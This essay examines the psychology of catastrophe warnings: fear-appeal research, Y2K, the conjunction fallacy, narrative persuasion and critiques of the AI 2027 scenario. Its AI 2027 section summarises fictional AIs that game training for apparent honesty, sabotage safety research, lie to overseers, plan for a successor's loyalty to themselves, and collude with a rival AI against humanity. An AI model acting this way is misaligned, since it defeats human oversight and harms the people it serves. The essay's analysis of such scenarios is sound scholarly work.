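In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published the largest test of fear appeals to date, a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* of 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. They compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received a less frightening message or none. On average, the fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

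Messages that also told people how to deal with the threat had about twice the effect of messages that did not (0.43 versus 0.21), which supports Witte's emphasis on efficacy. But frightening messages without such advice still had a positive average effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. These findings are evidence against the avoidance half of her model.

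Other psychologists dispute this. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues argued in 2013 that a proper test must vary both threat and efficacy and measure what people do. Only a handful of experiments qualified, and in those a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. In 2018 several of the same researchers objected that Tannenbaum's average relied too heavily on attitudes and intentions, which are easy to report. Their stricter criteria give a more relevant answer, but from far less data.

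A 2024 experiment on climate messages with 59,440 people in 63 countries suggests that a message's effect depends on the action being measured. Frightening news about climate change increased people's willingness to share information on social media by about 12%, more than any of the ten other approaches. None of the eleven increased the effort people put into a tedious task that got real trees planted, and some reduced it. Most of the older studies dealt with health and safety, where one person can usually do something useful. They are weak evidence about warnings of nuclear war or new technology, where governments and companies control the remedy.

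### Joy's self-copying machines

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He worried about robots, genetically engineered organisms and nanotechnology, meaning machines built on the scale of molecules. Unlike bombs, all three might make copies of themselves. Joy also thought that small groups could eventually build them, because they would need knowledge more than rare materials or huge factories. He proposed "relinquishment," an agreement among researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

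Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000) borrows its scenarios from other people. Its firmest evidence was the growth of computing power, from which Joy expected machines by 2030 about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That assumes power doubles every eighteen months, which gives twenty doublings in thirty years and an increase of about 1.05 million times. If power doubles every two years, the increase is only about 33,000 times. Neither figure shows that anyone could build a molecular machine that copies itself, and nobody had built one. For the overall danger, Joy quoted the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of survival. Both estimates were personal judgements, not calculations from a trend.

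Much of the warning's credibility came from Joy's career, which he had spent building technology. A campaigner against technology would have been easy to ignore. Joy also tested how much an author's credibility should count. He quoted a long passage about people drifting into dependence on machines, then revealed that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with homemade bombs. Joy was appalled by Kaczynski but saw some merit in the reasoning and thought he had to confront it.

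The researchers John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had traced where the technology was heading but overlooked how society resists inventions it dislikes, as it had with genetically modified food. This is a good objection to a forecast that assumes nobody will react, but it is less effective against Joy, because he was trying to provoke a reaction.

Governments did not relinquish any of the technologies, and the United States started a national nanotechnology programme the same year. In 2005 Joy and Kurzweil made a narrower objection, criticising the American government for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. People kept reading the essay, and researchers used it in a survey of experts in 2025. Much of it can't be scored until 2030.

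### The year 2000 problem and warnings that defeat themselves

The warning about the year 2000 computer bug was much more specific than Joy's essay, and its deadline passed three months before the essay appeared. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many programs would read "00" as 1900. A bank might then calculate interest for minus 99 years. Experts warned of failures in payrolls, power grids and air traffic control. The US Commerce Department estimated that American organisations alone spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

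Programmers took the quiet night as proof that they had done their job, and sceptics took it as proof that there had been little to fix. The quiet night fits both explanations. This is the usual problem in judging a fear appeal, because a warning that prevents the harm it predicts looks false afterwards. To tell the explanations apart, an investigator has to look at systems or places where people did not act on the warning.

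Suppose that 500 firms repair their payroll systems and 500 similar firms don't. If 5 of the repaired systems fail and 100 of the others do, the repairs prevented about 95 failures. If only 6 of the others fail, the repairs prevented about one. Real comparisons are messier:

| Comparison | Sign that the danger was real | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired systems with unrepaired ones | The unrepaired systems fail more often. | Owners may have skipped only the systems they knew to be harmless. |
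| A repaired system with an old copy whose clock a tester sets forward | The old copy fails. | The failure may be trivial, or may have been easy to fix afterwards. |
| Countries that spent heavily with countries that did not | The low spenders suffer more. | They may have had fewer computers, or bought software that others had already repaired. |
| Failures before the repairs with failures after them | Programs that handle future dates fail early. | Early failures may involve only the simplest faults. |

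Some of this evidence supports the programmers. A Michigan grocer sued the supplier of his cash registers in 1997 because they crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. In early 2000, an unfixed program at a hospital in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

The comparison between countries supports the sceptics. Italy and Russia prepared late for the Y2K bug and spent little, yet neither suffered a serious breakdown. The economist John Quiggin used such cases to argue that much of the spending had been unnecessary. Both countries used software that had been fixed elsewhere, which explains part of this, but it would have to explain nearly all of it for the predictions of general collapse to be right. Most likely, the faults were real and worth fixing in important systems,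 but the worst forecasts overestimated how far a failure would spread.

Similar comparisons are possible for Carson's warnings, because scientists could measure eggshells from before, during and after the heavy use of DDT. They are much harder for nuclear war. There has been no nuclear war in the four decades since *The Day After*, but that could be because people heeded the warnings, because the danger was never great, or because of luck, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the film. People who issue warnings can make them easier to score later by naming in advance a group that probably won't listen and stating what they expect to happen to it.

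## 1978 to 2005: experiments on how a detailed story changes judged probability

Adams's survey found that *The Day After* did not change how likely Americans thought a nuclear war was. But since the 1970s, psychologists had been finding in experiments on less momentous events that people who imagined an event, or read how it might come about, usually judged it more probable than people who had done neither.

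### Imagining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment held before the 1976 American presidential election, in which 97 undergraduates were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl, one of the prestigious games that end the season, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

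Earlier researchers had found that people who explain how an event might happen come to expect it more, and had attributed this to the causal links that explaining creates. Carroll asked some students to explain the event as well as imagine it, and their answers were no different from those of students who only imagined it. He concluded that imagining was enough, because people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. To demonstrate this heuristic, Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

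Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported in 1982 that imagining personal events had the same effect. People who pictured themselves being arrested, for example, thought an arrest more likely to happen to them. The researchers also visited homeowners in Tempe, Arizona, where a company was about to sell cable television. They described the benefits of cable to some and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. This is unusually good evidence that imagining something can change what people buy. It is weaker evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more probable, because the homeowners may have subscribed because cable had become more attractive to them, whereas nobody wants the events in a catastrophe scenario.

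### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Poland was under martial law, and a Soviet invasion was easy to picture. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Under the conjunction rule, the two events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, but the second group's average estimate was more than three times the first group's.

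The forecasters gave a similar pattern of answers about oil. In an earlier test, 245 Canadian students had also answered this way about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people.

| Outcome alone | Average | Outcome with a cause | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US-Soviet relations | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in American oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and 30% fall in consumption | 0.36% |
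| Flood somewhere in North America | 2.2% | Earthquake in California that causes a flood | 3.1% |

These are geometric means, which Rasmussen's team also used for control rods. The geometric mean of three answers is the cube root of their product. Answers of 0.1%, 0.1% and 10% have an ordinary average of 3.4% but a geometric mean of 0.46%, so one alarmed forecaster can't dominate the result.

The gap matters even though the probabilities are small. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an event happens, and each group trades at the price implied by its average estimate. A trader could buy a ticket on the break in relations from the first group for 14 cents and sell the second group a ticket on both the invasion and the break for 47 cents. The trader would gain at least 33 cents, because the first ticket would pay out whenever the second did.

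Tversky and Kahneman thought the cause misled people by suggesting an easier question. A forecaster who reads about an invasion of Poland naturally wonders how likely a break would be if the invasion happened, and might answer 40%. The chance of both events is that figure multiplied by the chance of the invasion, so if the invasion has a 1% chance, the answer is 0.4%. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people used the higher number as an anchor and adjusted too little from it, not that they deliberately answered the wrong question.

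One experiment tested whether the causal link between age and heart attacks mattered. It asked 115 students about Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey. They chose which was more probable, that he had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55. The second cannot be more probable than the first, but 58% chose it. When a new group saw a version in which the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G., only 29% made the mistake.

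A cause has the most effect when readers find it believable but would not have thought of it. In another experiment, students read about John P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked what the police might discover about him. In one group, 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The figure was 50% in a second group, where the statement about the killing added that he did it "to prevent him from talking to the police". Adding the motive makes the claim less probable, because it excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence, but it also gives readers a reason they might not have thought of.

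By the same reasoning, naming an obvious cause should raise an event's judged probability only a little. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the effect was smaller for oil than for Poland because anyone who pictures a collapse in oil consumption already thinks of higher prices. This could also help explain Adams's result. Americans had been imagining nuclear war for decades by 1983, so a film about one may not have made it much easier to imagine.

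Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. One reason is that a story follows a single chain of events. A plan with seven steps, each with an independent 90% chance of working, has only a 48% chance of succeeding (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Its success makes a convincing story because every step is likely. Failure is slightly more probable, but it is harder to tell as a story because it can happen at any of seven points, each unlikely.

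### Unpacking the possibilities

In 1994 Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a more general account, support theory. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis A against its alternative B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Tversky and Koehler used "support" to mean the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a description. Breaking a description into parts, which they called unpacking, usually increases its total support because it reminds people of cases they had overlooked or makes those cases more vivid. In one of their experiments, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were due to natural causes. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these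 added up to 73%.

Suppose a reader's support for "a disaster will happen" is 1 and for "no disaster will happen" is 9. The judged probability of disaster is 1/10, or 10%. An author then describes three ways the disaster could happen, and the reader's support for each is 1. The judged probability rises to 3/12, or 25%. If the reader also thinks of several ways the disaster could fail to happen, and support for "no disaster will happen" rises from 9 to 27, the probability falls back to 3/30, or 10%. A catastrophe scenario usually describes only ways the disaster could happen.

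The theory also suggests a problem with the row called "other" that Kaplan and Garrick wanted to add to their tables of risk. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked car mechanics and laypeople why a car might fail to start. On average, people gave a 22% probability to causes other than the battery, fuel system or engine. When the researchers listed some of those other causes, such as the ignition or the starting system, the average rose to 44%. People apparently give too little weight to a category when its contents aren't listed.

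Unpacking can also lead people to give probabilities that cannot all be right. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants judged the probability of each possible diagnosis in three medical cases. Their probabilities for each case should have added up to 100%, but the totals were higher, and they rose further when the list of diagnoses was longer. According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, when exactly one of two possibilities must be true, people's probabilities for them add up to about 100% on average, and the excess over 100% grows with the number of possibilities.

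In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock reported the same problem in political experts. He asked specialists to consider possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan, and then to work through more detailed scenarios of how each might come about. The experts raised their probabilities for one future after another without lowering the rest enough, so the totals went well above 100%. Suppose an expert gives four futures, only one of which can happen, probabilities of 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%. These add up to 130%. Dividing each by 1.3 gives about 31%, 27%, 23% and 19%, which add up to 100%, but a reader still couldn't tell which of the four the expert had exaggerated.

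The experts who were otherwise better forecasters did worse in these exercises. Tetlock called people who explain events by one big theory hedgehogs, and people who draw on many ideas foxes. Foxes were usually more accurate, partly because they changed their minds more readily. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs by 19%. The same openness made foxes more willing to believe each new scenario, while hedgehogs resisted, though not always for good reasons. Tetlock and Lebow found in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001) that experts strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently.

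Tetlock's exercises show a risk in using scenarios to open people's minds, as Wack did at Shell. The experts considered more possibilities, but their forecasts tended to become less accurate because they gave too much probability to dramatic changes that did not happen. Considering more possibilities may be enough for a company's planners, but a scenario offered as a forecast also needs to be accurate.

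### Absorbed readers and the fiction label

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) studied what happens when people are absorbed in a story longer than the single sentence the Istanbul forecasters read. They measured this absorption, which they called narrative transportation, with a questionnaire of fifteen statements. Readers rated each statement, such as "I could picture myself in the scene of the events described in the narrative," from 1 to 7, so total scores could range from 15 to 105.

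In three of the four experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Green and Brock told some students that it came from a newspaper and others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. The students then estimated how often such stabbings happen and said whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised. Across the three experiments combined, the more absorbed readers thought violence more common and favoured tighter restrictions on patients. In the second experiment, Green and Brock also asked readers to circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about four passages on average, and the less absorbed half between ten and eleven.

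Labeling the story as fact or fiction made no consistent difference. Readers were just as absorbed when they thought it was fiction, and on most measures their beliefs matched the story as closely. In the third experiment, some students read that the events had been a doctor's dream, and this did not reliably weaken the effect either. But about a third of the readers in each of these experiments could not correctly say afterwards whether the story was supposed to be true, so they may not have noticed the label.

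These results also leave open whether absorption changed beliefs or merely accompanied the change. In their fourth experiment, Green and Brock used a gentler story, about a starving boy and his dog, and had students confirm before reading whether it was fiction. They also told some students to look for words too difficult for a ten-year-old, which made the story less absorbing. On a seven-point scale of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, students who had read the story averaged 4.75 and a comparison group averaged 4.50. Students looking for difficult words were less influenced than those who read normally (4.65 versus 4.86), which is better evidence that absorption was a cause of the change in beliefs.

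The fiction label again had no detectable effect, although nearly everyone remembered it. But each label had only about 80 readers, and the story moved beliefs by only about 0.4 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect even if the label had halved the story's influence. The experiment also measured beliefs about values, which a reader can reasonably take from a fable. The questions about stabbings are closer to the judgements readers make about catastrophe scenarios.

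Appel and Maleckar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, tried a stronger label. They gave 186 online participants either an unrelated text or the murder story, which was labelled as non-fiction, as fiction, or as a fake whose author had falsely claimed it was true. Readers of all three versions thought psychiatric patients more dangerous than the comparison group did, by 0.96 standard deviations for non-fiction, 1.12 for fiction and 0.59 for the fake. The story therefore had about half as much effect when labelled a fake as when labelled fiction. Appel and Maleckar attributed the difference to readers being less absorbed in a story they had been told was fake.

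Both teams used the same unusually gripping murder story, and reviews of a wider range of stories report smaller effects. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, combined 37 studies of beliefs with 7,376 participants. The average correlation between reading or watching a story and agreeing with it was 0.17, or about 3% of the variation in people's beliefs. Their results on fiction labels were mixed. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a review of 25 studies, found an average correlation of 0.063 and no significant effect for printed stories. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* found that fiction about conspiracies did not persuade its audience.

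Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, conclude that labeling a story as fact or fiction usually does not change how absorbed people are, although it can affect other responses. In one set of studies, some readers examined a story's arguments more critically when they thought it was factual, so a fiction label may make people less critical. None of these experiments tested a disclaimer like Citrini Research's "a scenario, not a prediction", which marks the events as invented but still worth taking seriously.

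### What people mean by "probable"

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that many supposed errors in judging probability come from the questions people are asked. His main target was the best-known problem in Tversky and Kahneman's paper, which describes Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. More than 80% of people rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller."

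Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, pointed out that in ordinary speech "probable" can also mean plausible or believable. The description of Linda is not needed to compare the mathematical probabilities of the two statements, because the conjunction rule gives the answer without it. People expect a speaker to say only what is relevant, so they may think the researcher is asking which statement fits Linda better.

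Researchers gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the rule. The researchers then asked the students to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know the word. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation. The sample was small, and the students may have explained the word differently from how they understood it when solving the problem. But the result supports the view that many people were judging plausibility.

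This objection is weaker against other experiments. The Istanbul forecasters used probability professionally and answered in percentages. The objection does not apply at all to a bet that Tversky and Kahneman offered students, because the question did not use the word "probability" and a mistake could cost them money. The bet used a die with four green faces and two red ones, and students would win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up in twenty rolls. About 65% of those playing for money chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can appear only if the shorter one does.

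Hertwig and Gigerenzer also found that people made fewer errors when asked about frequencies, for example how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman had found the same thing in 1983, but thought it happened because counting people helps to show that one group contains the other. In 2001 Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman ran a joint test, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The error disappeared only when they asked about frequencies, used clearer wording and dropped the irrelevant options from the list. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about why.

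Later studies have repeatedly reproduced the basic error, which *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration* describes as robust across different groups of people and kinds of task. But the error is easier to reduce than the Linda problem made it seem. The economists Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin found in 2010 that a small payment for the right answer made it less common, and that letting people discuss the problem in groups of three reduced it much further. The cause is still in dispute. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* found the error in guesses about drawing marbles from boxes, with no stereotype or story to mislead anyone.

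### When a story is information

A second objection is that a story can rightly raise a reader's estimate by pointing out something the reader had missed. Suppose a forecaster in Istanbul thinks of a few routes to a diplomatic break and puts their total probability at 0.14%. A colleague then mentions a possible invasion of Poland. The forecaster gives the invasion a 1% chance and a break after it a 40% chance, which adds 0.4% and raises the estimate for a break by any route to 0.54%. This is consistent with the rules of probability, because the forecaster rates a break by any route (0.54%) as more probable than an invasion followed by a break (0.4%).

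The Istanbul experiment can't rule this out, because each forecaster saw only one version. The two averages are inconsistent with each other, but that does not show which group was wrong. Those who read about Poland may have overestimated its importance, or the others may have forgotten it. None of the events in the table happened in 1983, but both groups had thought them very unlikely, so the outcome does not show which group judged better. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (2018) takes a similar objection further, arguing that people learn from the combined statement itself.

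Learning is a poor explanation for several of the other results. Carroll's students already knew that Carter might win, so they learned nothing new by imagining it. The students who judged Mr. F. had both statements in front of them, as did those who bet on the die. Tetlock's experts gave probabilities that added up to more than 1, which should not happen when a forecaster has merely learned of a new route.

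Even a reader who learns something from a catastrophe scenario may get a biased sample, because an author who describes one overlooked route to disaster has usually not looked as hard for overlooked ways of avoiding it. A reader can partly correct for this by estimating the chance of the disaster by any route, and then spending as long on reasons it might not happen.

### "Burdensome Details"

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, used these experiments to criticize people who make predictions about technology. His essay *Burdensome Details* warns that futurists could get people to believe many unsupported claims by including a few strong ones. He gives the example of a story in which China rejects an arms-control agreement and a nanotechnological war follows, and asks how the author knows that the country will be China. Evidence that such a war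 is possible does not support the claim that China will be the country to reject the agreement, although both are part of the same story.

Yudkowsky noted that the Istanbul forecasters could not have avoided the error by comparing the two statements, since each of them saw only one. He advised treating the word "and" as a warning and dividing the probability by at least four. That figure is only a rule of thumb from one experiment, in which the higher group's average was 3.4 times the lower group's. He also suggested that the forecasters should have thought of other reasons for a diplomatic break. That would have helped the group that saw only the break, but Tetlock's experiments with experts show that it can lead to errors unless people also check that their probabilities add up.

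In the essay, Yudkowsky measures improbability in bits, which can be added together. One bit is a chance of one in two, and each further bit halves it. In a 1981 experiment, 68% of people thought it more likely that President Reagan would both support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than that he would support unwed mothers. Yudkowsky assigns one bit to the cut in aid and four bits, or one in 16, to the support for unwed mothers. The total is five bits, or one in 32, about 3%. Someone who averaged the two would get two and a half bits, or about 18%, and would think the pair more likely than the support alone. Psychologists have proposed this kind of averaging as one explanation for the conjunction fallacy.

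Simple addition works only if the details are independent. Otherwise, how much a new detail lowers the story's probability depends on how likely that detail is given the rest of the story. If nine out of ten large falls in oil consumption would come with a sharp rise in prices, mentioning the rise lowers the probability by only a tenth. Similarly, in a story about a technological race, specifying that the rival is Chinese lowers the probability only slightly if no other country could compete, whereas naming the month in which the race ends lowers it a great deal.

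## 2025: AI 2027 and the dispute over its authority

*AI 2027* features a Chinese rival and names the month in which humanity probably loses its last chance, but these improbable details did not put readers off. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, and Rodriguez and Cox report that Vice President JD Vance read it. Critics and authors have argued ever since about whether the forecasting or the storytelling drew that attention.

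### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the present to mid-2025 and then asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments, companies and AIs, and took comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI policy and dozens in technical research. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, volunteered to make the result readable, and his co-authors credited him with "the fun parts of the story."

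The tabletop exercises have the same weakness as Kahn's imagined wars, since they record what the players believe. They can still reveal moves that an author working alone would miss.

The team says it was not aiming at any particular outcome when it wrote the first ending, in which humanity dies. It wrote the second because it also wanted to depict a more hopeful future, and the *Footnotes* say this was harder because the team was steering towards a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The first ending is therefore closer to a forecast than the second.

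Building a scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next can miss the most likely story, even when the author isn't aiming for a particular ending. Suppose party A has a 60% chance of winning an election and would then be equally likely to adopt any of three policies. Party B has a 40% chance of winning and would then have a 90% chance of adopting its favourite policy. An author who picks the most likely event at each step will write that party A wins and adopts one of its three policies, which has a 20% chance of happening. The most likely story overall, at 36%, is that party B wins and adopts its favourite policy.

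The AI Futures Project stated its goal as "predictive accuracy", although 2027 was only the team's most likely year for general AI, and its members' medians were later. The team explained the gap by pointing to possible shocks. If a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, a story made of likely events would include none of them. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Most shocks would delay AI, so a story that leaves them all out will tend to predict it too early.

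### From coding assistants to loss of control

OpenBrain, the story's leading company, builds AIs that are good at AI research and uses them to build better ones. The table's last column compares the company's progress in algorithms with what its staff could achieve without AI.

| Date in the story | System | What it does | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Writes code under close supervision | 1.5 times |
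| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Works in teams, each managed by a human researcher | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Takes over all the coding | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | About 50 times |

These multipliers are smaller than the size of the workforce would suggest. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but they have to wait for computers to run their experiments on. Better algorithms have also produced about half of past progress in AI, and more computing power has produced the rest. The *Footnotes* therefore estimate that Agent-3's fourfold speed-up in algorithms only doubles the overall pace of progress.

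In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. By the autumn, China's leading company is two months behind OpenBrain, so OpenBrain would give up its lead if it paused.

OpenBrain loses control because nobody can set an AI's goals directly. In training, the company rewards its AIs for succeeding at difficult tasks and, to a lesser extent, for honesty. But outside a few areas where researchers can check the answers, they can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. Agent-4 ends up with the goals that earned the best scores, which are to succeed at tasks and push AI research forward. It regards the company's rules much as an ambitious chief executive regards regulations, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

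Agent-3 notices signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and a whistleblower tells the press. In one ending, a committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of politicians and generals by being extremely useful to them, and later strikes a bargain with its Chinese counterpart at humanity's expense. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the links between copies of Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers. It catches Agent-4 lying and replaces it with a weaker system whose reasoning people can read.

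In AI 2027, humanity's survival depends on two committee members changing their minds. Both endings also depend on somebody noticing the sabotage, and in a note Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "very plausible that such scheming would not be caught". They expected the hopeful branch to need some luck even before the vote.

### The case for being specific

AI 2027 concedes that its task is "an impossible task", comparable to predicting how a third world war would go. It defends the attempt by pointing to the American military, which plays out wars over Taiwan without knowing whether one will happen. The team argues that writing out the whole sequence made them notice questions they had overlooked and change their minds about what was likely. It also gave opponents something definite to criticize, and the team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios.

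Max Harms, a reader who mostly liked AI 2027, doubted that one American company would be so far ahead of the others. The AI Futures Project answered that most industries have a leader, and that during very fast progress even a short lead becomes a large gap in ability. Another reader, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4, which runs OpenBrain's network security, does nothing while the humans decide to restrain it. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested several explanations, including that the committee might act before Agent-4 learned of its decision, but he acknowledged that readers might see the objection as a reason to doubt the hopeful ending.

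AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) takes up both objections in a new scenario, which puts two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain and revisits whether Agent-4 would accept being shut down. This is fairly good evidence for the authors' argument, since a general warning about powerful AI would have given Harms and Dai nothing so specific to dispute.

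The team also invited sceptics to bet. The programmer Diego Basch staked $100 at even odds that no AI would match the scenario's "superhuman coder" by the end of 2028. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than the scenario Kokotajlo had written in 2021. Under the published terms, the team wins $800 if *AI 2027* is at least as accurate and loses $100 if it isn't, so the team needs a one-in-nine chance of winning to break even on average. The team member who announced the bet still complained that they were "basically giving money away to Jan". The judges may include Philip Tetlock, who had found that experts in his research gave too much probability to detailed scenarios.

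Bets and dates make the early part of AI 2027 much easier to score than the ending. A correct prediction about coding agents in 2026 would be some evidence about the pace of progress, but very little about whether an AI like Agent-4 would betray its makers.

### Whether the storytelling does the persuading

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called AI 2027 a work of fiction "crafted to look like science" and argued that it persuades mainly through narrative technique. He had read a little of it in draft, so the many people consulted on it did not necessarily support it.

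With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, Marcus identified several techniques in "AI 2027". It uses fairly neutral language early on and more emotional language later. It also turns from engineering to politics when the engineering gets difficult. For example, readers learn how advanced Agent-3 is from the president's reaction to a briefing. Marcus complained that each new agent appears with little explanation of how it was built. Agent-2 improves because its copies produce training data day and night, but he pointed out that such data works best in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. Nobody can check an AI's invented answer about the effect of a 30% tariff on the world economy.

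Some of Marcus's criticism is unfair. He dismissed the two breakthroughs behind Agent-3 as science-fiction jargon, but researchers had already published both ideas. One is to let an AI reason in a richer internal code instead of written words, and the other is to train it repeatedly on the results of its own slower, more careful work. He also wrote that AI 2027 never considers working with China. In the scenario, American diplomats discuss an arms-control treaty in August 2027, and in the disastrous ending China's leader offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, but the US president refuses the offer.

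His main complaint still holds after these corrections. AI 2027 names plausible routes to Agent-3 but doesn't show that they will work, let alone by March 2027.

AI 2027 supported its story with supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after AIs take over research, the goals AIs might develop, and computer security. Marcus found the timelines supplement thoughtful, but thought it showed only that superhuman coding *could* arrive in 2027. By his reading, just one of the forecasters consulted gave it even odds of arriving by then. The story also requires other steps, such as AIs acquiring their own goals and acting on them against people. Marcus made up probabilities for eight such steps and multiplied them to get a total near zero.

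Marcus's claim about persuasion is harder to assess because he analysed the text, not its readers. The experiments on absorbed readers make his suspicion reasonable. To test it, researchers would have to give the story to one group and the supplements to another, then compare what each group came to believe.

### How much one bottleneck would matter

Other critics left the prose alone and questioned the mechanism. Steve Newman, a software engineer, noted that the team expected the journey to full superintelligence to take about a hundred years without AI researchers, and about one year with them. He thought this ran into Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when a speed-up applies to only part of a job. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by:

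1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AIs do 99% of the research a thousand times faster and the remaining 1% at the old speed, the whole job goes about 91 times faster. Speeding up the 99% even more could not make the whole job more than 100 times faster. If 10% of the work stays at the old speed, the limit is 10 times.

The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that by the stage in question, the AIs are supposed to be better than the best humans at every part of the research, so no 1% remains that only people can do. He accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious bottleneck. The remaining disagreement is about how much more a brilliant researcher can learn from the same computers. Greenblatt guessed that the best employee at an AI company uses them about ten times as well as the typical one, and thought it reasonable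 to expect a further hundredfold improvement from AIs. He acknowledged that extrapolating so far beyond any researcher who has ever lived might look aggressive.

A smaller objection, about tariffs, was easier to answer. The technology writer Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data centre by 15% to 17%. But the computing power used to train the largest AIs was growing about fourfold a year, so a 17% setback would delay that growth by about six weeks. The team allowed for a delay of a few months.

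### The curve behind the date

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the code behind the timelines. One of the team's two models used a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. The model started at 15 minutes in early 2025, and the first doubling took four and a half months. In one version every doubling took the same time. In another, which the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

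T(n) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

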